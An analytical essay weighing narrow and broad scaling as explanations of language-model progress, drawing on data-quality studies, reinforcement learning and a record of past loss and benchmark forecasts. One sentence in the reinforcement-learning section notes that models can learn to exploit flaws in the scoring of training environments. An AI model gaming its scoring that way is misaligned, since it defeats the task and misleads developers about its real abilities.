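Ho and colleagues' division does not count better training text separately. Patel and Han (2026) measured its effect directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. They could not compare the models' losses because the models had learned from different text, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

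At 10¹⁹ operations, training on the newer text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and the newer recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were almost independent, so together they made training 44 times as efficient. Better text accounted for about two thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

The oldest collection had about 9 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10¹⁹ operations needs only about 6 billion, so if the researchers kept near that ratio, the oldest collection had enough text for the models. In that case the whole 12-fold gain came from better text rather than more text, which isn't scaling in the narrow sense. Developers had learned to extract text more cleanly and to train classifiers that pick out the most useful pages.

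These figures may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the runs behind them used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3's training run. Patel and Han suspect that data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, while a large model can learn from almost anything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which would make the model worse. Their study period begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the figures leave out the switch to transformers, the design change whose value grew most with scale. Patel and Han add that many later innovations matter mainly because they keep huge training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

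An earlier experiment had shown how much suitable training text can help a model. In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write millions of short stories with words that a typical three- or four-year-old would know. They kept the stories varied by including a few randomly chosen words and features, such as dialogue or an unhappy ending, in each request. They then trained very small transformers only on these stories.

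Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on simple stories, learned to write several consistent paragraphs with almost perfect grammar. Models of about 125 million parameters trained on ordinary web text, including the smallest GPT-2, rarely stayed coherent for long. When GPT-4 graded the stories, grammar scores improved at smaller model sizes than consistency scores did. OpenAI needed more than a billion parameters in 2019 to get from plausible phrases to coherent paragraphs, but far smaller models could do it when the text was simple enough.

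Eldan and Li also tried prompts that require a small inference. In one, a girl who likes cats and dogs asks for a dog and her mother refuses, so she would sensibly ask for a cat next. The larger of their small models could often complete prompts like this. The inference has the form "A or B; not A; so B", but children's stories contain so many refusals and second choices that a model could learn the pattern without learning the rule.

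Coherence and breadth improved together across the GPT models, but *TinyStories* shows that a small model can be coherent on a narrow range of subjects. Its models can write only about a toddler's world, while a model that writes about contracts, cells and code needs room for far more words and facts. Scale may therefore have been necessary for the breadth of GPT-2 and GPT-3 rather than for coherence as such. A defender of scaling can also point out that much larger models wrote the stories. Scale may have been needed to produce the training data even if a small network could learn from it, although in principle a person could have written the same text.

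### Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools

Raschka attributes a language model's performance to three layers. Pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge to a task. The harness is the software that connects the model to files, search engines and other programs. This division is too neat, since reinforcement learning can surely teach a model new strategies as well as help it use what it already knows. But it is a useful reminder that published results usually measure all three layers together.

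The reinforcement learning behind much of o3's gain can also be a form of scaling. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum discussion, suggests that progress recently accelerated because the compute for reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with the compute for pretraining. Such a boost can happen only once, because further increases require far more compute. If a developer uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, multiplying that 1% by a hundred roughly doubles the total compute, but another hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about fifty. On this account, the faster progress should have ended less than a year ahead of the long-term trend.

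Epoch AI's data from April 2026 don't fit that prediction well, because they show a lasting difference in slope as well as a single jump. But they don't refute it, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, and some could still have been catching up.

A similar worry is that models succeed on harder tasks only by reasoning at ever greater length, in which case progress will stop when the tokens become too expensive. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues otherwise. A reader of that post suggests comparing how fast the cost per task doubles with how fast the time horizon doubles. If cost doubles faster, developers are paying more for each hour of task length. If it doubles more slowly, something other than extra spending on each task must be improving the models.

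The faster progress may depend on the newer kinds of support. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, the fourth of Epoch AI's measures, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. It also warns that the three measures where progress did speed up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reward the right ones.

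This limitation matters more to the question of logic than any argument about cost does. If reinforcement learning had improved a general faculty of reasoning, scores on WeirdML should have benefited too. The evidence is thin, because only about a year of results predates reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. OpenAI's unit distance result also came from a model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics, though its training surely included mathematics. Still, the pattern looks more like many overlapping trained skills than one principle that suddenly applies everywhere.

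Developers also have to build the tasks that models practise on. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with its own tasks and scoring method. Intensive training can teach the model to exploit flaws in the scoring. One network learns from all of these environments, so they aren't the separate modules of Branwen's weak hypothesis. But somebody still has to decide which abilities to teach and how to recognise success, and making a next-token predictor larger wouldn't by itself replace those decisions.

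### What remains for narrow and broad scaling

The fairest test of narrow scaling is a recent pair of training runs by the AI company Magic. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the first run matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute, roughly half of what GPT-3 took. The second run used ten times as much compute as the first and beat every openly available base model at predicting text. The runs show that models with equal loss can differ 50-fold in training compute, and that adding compute to a good recipe still lowers loss.

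Anthropic's figures suggest the same for the most capable models. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far less. That upper limit is still about 300 times GPT-3's compute. But Kaplan says algorithms have improved so fast that total training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's abilities than its loss.

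Narrow scaling explains part of the history, and probably most of the difference between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models, which were trained the same way. It does not explain the progress from GPT-4 to the Olympiad, when OpenAI's loss hardly changed. The fall in loss since then could be due to scaling, better text or better methods, and better methods are the explanation best supported by the published figures. Anyone who expects general logic from next-token prediction alone has to extrapolate from the part of the record that ended around 2023.

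Broad scaling fits the later years better because it includes the compute used for reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, but nobody outside the companies can see how much that was. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. But compute for experiments helps people, and increasingly AI systems, find better methods. If that also counts as scaling, the hypothesis means little more than that well-equipped laboratories build better models.

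A stricter version of the scaling hypothesis would exclude research and hold methods fixed. A developer could test it by training one base model on one set of reinforcement-learning tasks with different amounts of compute, then publishing the scores on problems unlike those in training. OpenAI did something similar for reasoning time, but only on the unit distance problem. Until companies publish such results for reinforcement learning too, broad scaling remains the better explanation of recent progress, though it is harder to test.

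## What past forecasts show about extrapolating

Broad scaling can explain most of the recent progress, but people settled on that explanation when they already knew the results. Forecasts are a harder test because nobody can adjust them afterwards. Forecasters have been most accurate about a future model's loss, less accurate about its benchmark scores, and least accurate about its particular abilities, which few have tried to predict.

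### Predicting loss

The best-documented success is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company describes fitting the curve L = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the irreducible loss, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without looking at partial results, and it closely matched GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. The trend therefore held over four orders of magnitude, at least when the methods stayed the same. (OpenAI published the forecast only after it had succeeded.)

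Branwen's forecast from 2020 is harder to score. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he calculated that a GPT-4 with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would have a loss of 1.24 if the trend continued. OpenAI's published losses for GPT-4 are for code, so they can't be used to check this. An outside forecaster predicted a loss of 1.87 per word, and *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions* compares this with an estimated 1.85. But the forecaster got that estimate by converting GPT-4's score on the MMLU exam questions to a loss with a straight-line fit, so the comparison mostly tests the forecaster's prediction of the MMLU score.

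Branwen also made a bolder calculation, which he called irresponsible. He assumed that GPT-3's loss was twice a person's and calculated from the formula that a model would reach the human level with 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the largest training runs kept doubling in size every 3.4 months, they would reach that amount in 2027. Compute has grown far more slowly. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a 7,000th of that amount, yet systems that year proved theorems no person had proved. His figure for human-level prediction was a poor guide to when models would match people at particular tasks.

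Forecasts by date are riskier than forecasts by compute because they also depend on budgets and new methods. A forecast that extended the slow decline in OpenAI's loss from 2022 to 2025 would have missed the much faster decline in 2026. Even with fixed methods, an accurate forecast can take many training runs. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They could not find a reliable law with only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but they found a rough one with 64 and an accurate one with 256. They still warn that small errors compound in extrapolation.

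### Predicting benchmark scores

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed, and OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) falls roughly as a power of compute. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the group OpenAI chose to show and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

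OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because it can't estimate a pass rate that is almost zero. The method therefore covers only problems that small models can sometimes solve. It can't predict the abilities that the limit claim is about, which small models may lack entirely. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) adds that OpenAI didn't describe its method in detail.

OpenAI admitted that some abilities were hard to predict. In one test, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 did much better, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong prediction.

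Independent forecasters have had mixed results. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems that his group had published. The best model at the time solved 6.9%. As Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*, the forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. He had thought even their forecast of just over 50% by 2025 was aggressive.

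The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model released on the date the forecasts were for. A day earlier the record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. Google had trained Minerva on a large amount of mathematical text, and the model wrote out its reasoning, unlike the models behind the earlier results. Someone who only extrapolated the old methods to larger models would have missed the jump.

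Forecasters did better once they had seen Minerva's result. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023. The result on MATH, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The result on MMLU was at the 66th percentile. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) also reports that he had correctly expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from larger models, but had forgotten that larger models would train on more text.

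Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, many of whom worked in AI. The table compares some of these forecasts with the earlier ones.

| Forecast for | Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2022 | MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| End of 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
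| End of 2025 | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| End of 2025 | Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| End of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |

Respondents forecast the FrontierMath score almost exactly, although the best score they knew of was 2%, or 24% if they had already seen o3's result. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks such as FrontierMath than those who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Good forecasts of next year's scores are therefore little evidence of which group is right about when machines will outperform people at every task.

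### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Benchmark scores are hard to forecast partly because of how benchmarks turn probabilities into scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines this process on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks with five families of models. On one set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Counting only the listed options, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, reduced that share to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced it further.

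To forecast a model's score on multiple-choice questions, a researcher would have to forecast the probability of each wrong option as well as that of the right answer. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the only wrong option 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't an option. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The right answer has become twice as likely, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model chooses the wrong option.

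Averaging over many benchmarks makes performance easier to predict. Gadre and colleagues showed in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) that they could predict average error across tasks from loss. But Lourie, Hu and Cho found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that only 18 of that study's 46 individual tasks improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores rose and then fell, got steadily worse, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

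Small changes in a study can also change the trend. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which used more answer options and differed in other details. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better methods may solve some of these problems, and their figure covers mostly small models. Still, a smooth loss curve is not enough to predict the score on a particular test.

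Even a smooth score can be hard to extrapolate, because different curves can fit the same early results. Suppose three models score 2%, 4% and 8% on a test of 500 questions, and each used ten times as much compute as the one before. A power law fits these scores exactly, but two S-curves, one with a ceiling of 40% and the other with a ceiling of 100%, fit almost as well. Both S-curves have the form K / (1 + (K/2 − 1) × r^(−n)), where K is the ceiling in percent, n is the number of tenfold increases in compute since the first model, and r is about 2.11 for the lower ceiling and 2.04 for the higher one.

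| Compute | Power law | S-curve, ceiling 40% | S-curve, ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 100 | 8% | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 13% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 20% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 64% | 28% | 42% |
| 1 million | 128% (impossible) | 33% | 60% |

At a compute of 100, the power law and the lower S-curve differ by two questions out of 500, while chance alone would typically move the score by about six questions. But at 100,000, the power law predicts 64% and the lower S-curve predicts 28%. The limit claim is about the ceiling, and the early scores contain almost no information about it. Knowing that progress follows an S-curve doesn't solve the problem either. Some people who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified had argued that it was on the steep part of its S-curve.

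### Predicting particular abilities

In 2020 Branwen wrote that he didn't know what future scaled-up models would learn. That December he added that almost no researcher would say publicly which abilities a model with a trillion or ten trillion parameters would have. His most specific guess was that benchmarks like WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, would fall by the time models reached ten trillion parameters. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, up from 81.6% for GPT-3.5. But nobody can properly judge the guess, because Branwen didn't define what it would mean for a benchmark to fall and OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret.

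Little had changed by November 2026, when Yudkowsky wrote, in a reply to OpenAI quoted by Mowshowitz, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast is a partial exception, but it predicted a score from compute rather than loss, and it covered a skill that smaller models already had. According to *GPT 4.5*, that model's developers say that loss is predictable but that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "mysterious ways".

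On the sceptical side, nostalgebraist made a more definite forecast in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). This unfinished essay breaks the case for scaling into four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling with more compute and data.
2. It could keep falling until only the real unpredictability of text is left.
3. A model that reached that point would have a large share of all human abilities.
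4. Models get smarter fast enough along the way for this to matter.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three steps but not the fourth, for a reason that had once made Branwen doubtful too: the loss at which models become intelligent might be far out of reach.

Enthusiasts based their case on GPT-3 seeming smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist objected that a prompt tests both whether a model can do a task and whether it can infer the task from the prompt, and that larger models are better at the second. The researcher janus gave an example in the comments. GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in words, and 76% when the prompt imitated Python documentation, although the second prompt contained no more information about how to sort. nostalgebraist also pointed out that BERT-Large, which is 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about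 as well on most tasks when researchers trained it on them directly.

In the essay, nostalgebraist therefore predicted that larger models would mainly become more reliable at what small ones could already do. They would sound more like they were reasoning abstractly but remain weak at it compared with their other abilities, and "little will come of it". nostalgebraist published the essay in November 2021, four months after writing it, and added a note no longer fully endorsing some of its claims.

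This forecast was wrong about language models in general, since mathematical reasoning became one of their strengths. But the essay was about models that only predict text. The systems behind the proofs of 2026 were also trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's models reached the Olympiad standard with little change in pretraining loss. The forecast may therefore have been partly right about scaling text prediction alone.

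In the comments, nostalgebraist also described human reasoning as a game between a "babbler", which produces arguments, and a "critic", which rejects most of them. On this view, a language model might do better inside a larger system that includes a critic. The idea anticipated later methods quite well, since reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and Lean rejects invalid steps in its proofs.

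Nostalgebraist also predicted that models would keep getting better at imitating abstraction for a long time without really having it, because storing compressed examples of reasoning is easier than learning to reason. This prediction is much harder to test, since a sceptic could describe almost any improvement in outputs this way. Only testing the model on altered problems or examining its internals could provide evidence against it.

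More recently, Cotra made ten forecasts for 2026, with an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an August post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reviews the forecasts. By then, AI systems had solved the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad. They had also roughly met the harder goal in mathematics, a paper good enough for a top journal, although they might not have been able to write it up well. They were still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests, and they could not match a strong human player at the new video game *Slay the Spire 2*.

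Across all five areas, Cotra thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. But the review notes that Cotra had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. The forecasts were therefore a better test of progress on well-defined problems than of progress on everything people do.

### How much each success should count

A success supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it was less likely under the alternatives. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the prior odds between the two hypotheses by this ratio gives the updated odds.

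This example compares three simplified hypotheses. Under "general reasoning", the limit claim is true. Under "imitation", models sound better as they grow but reason little better. Under "trained skills", models become excellent at tasks that developers can train them on and check, such as mathematics, without learning to reason in general. All the figures below are invented, and someone undecided starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one third.

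| | General reasoning | Imitation | Trained skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of coherent essays | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chance of new proofs by 2026 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Belief at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Belief after the essays | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| Belief after the proofs | 53% | 3% | 44% |

The essays barely help distinguish general reasoning from imitation, because even an imitator would probably learn to write them. Their likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. For the proofs the ratio is 0.30/0.02, or 15, which makes them strong evidence against imitation. But the proofs' ratio between general reasoning and trained skills is only 1.2, because both hypotheses make them about equally likely. Someone who gave an imitator a 10% chance of producing new proofs would get a ratio of 3 instead of 15. The exact figures are debatable, but the proofs are clearly stronger evidence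 than the essays, and they clearly count more against imitation than against trained skills.

Multiplying such ratios as if the milestones were independent would overstate the evidence. Suppose there are five milestones in mathematics, and each alone would favour general reasoning over imitation by 3 to 1. Multiplying gives 243 to 1. But if one new training method made all five possible, then once the first had happened, the other four were likely under either hypothesis. If each of those four has a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, the total is about 4.4 to 1. The 706 results that OpenAI released at once in October 2026 probably came from closely related systems, so they amount to far fewer than 706 separate pieces of evidence.

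Selection matters too, because companies announce successes more often than failures. A system with only a 2% chance of solving any given open problem would have a 98% chance of solving at least one out of 200. Without the number of attempts, outsiders can't tell such a system from a much better one. This problem affects OpenAI's unit distance result, although Anthropic reported a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. But selection can't explain everything. If a pure imitator had a one-in-a-million chance on each problem, it would have only a 0.02% chance of solving at least one out of 200.

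Hindsight also makes the sequence from phrases to essays to mathematics look orderly, because people chose these milestones after models had reached them. A single model's results can be much less orderly. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, up from around the 10th for GPT-3.5. But on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for younger secondary-school students, it scored 30 out of 150, the average for random guessing, while GPT-3.5 scored 36. Progress would also look slower in a history based on tasks involving weddings and video games than in one based on theorems. Milestones that someone names in advance, as Cotra did, are better evidence because nobody can choose them to fit the results.

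### The limits that sceptics proposed

Defenders of scaling often reply that models keep passing the limits sceptics propose. Branwen made this argument forcefully in 2020. He criticised experts who had confidently predicted failure without giving numbers, and challenged them to name a task and a score that would change their minds. A lot of evidence supports him. Someone told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities, but within two years of the 2021 forecasts models were solving more than two thirds of it. Branwen himself had suspected that the gains from scale would start to fade by about 100 billion parameters, and GPT-3 proved him wrong.

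However, some forecasts erred in the other direction, and people who remember only the failed limits forget them. Steinhardt's forecasters expected faster progress than they got on recognising images altered to fool the model. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI progress tournament* (2023) reports that an early analysis of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster AI progress than occurred. Branwen thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race between AI developers. In language and mathematics, though, the largest errors among these scored forecasts were underestimates, so the argument has some force there.

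A long list of broken limits is a good reason to distrust the next confident claim that models will never do some particular task, but it is much weaker evidence that no limit exists. Suppose models will eventually get stuck at a level nobody has named yet. Until then, they will pass every lower limit that sceptics propose, just as they would if they could improve forever. The likelihood ratio between "no limit" and "a limit further up" is therefore 1, so the list can't show where progress will end.

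Scale alone does not explain how models got past every limit. Google beat chance on Word in Context mainly by making a model larger, but Minerva's jump on MATH also depended on mathematical text and written-out reasoning. Sceptics who predicted that models would never solve such problems were wrong, though those who predicted only that larger next-token predictors would not be enough may still prove right.
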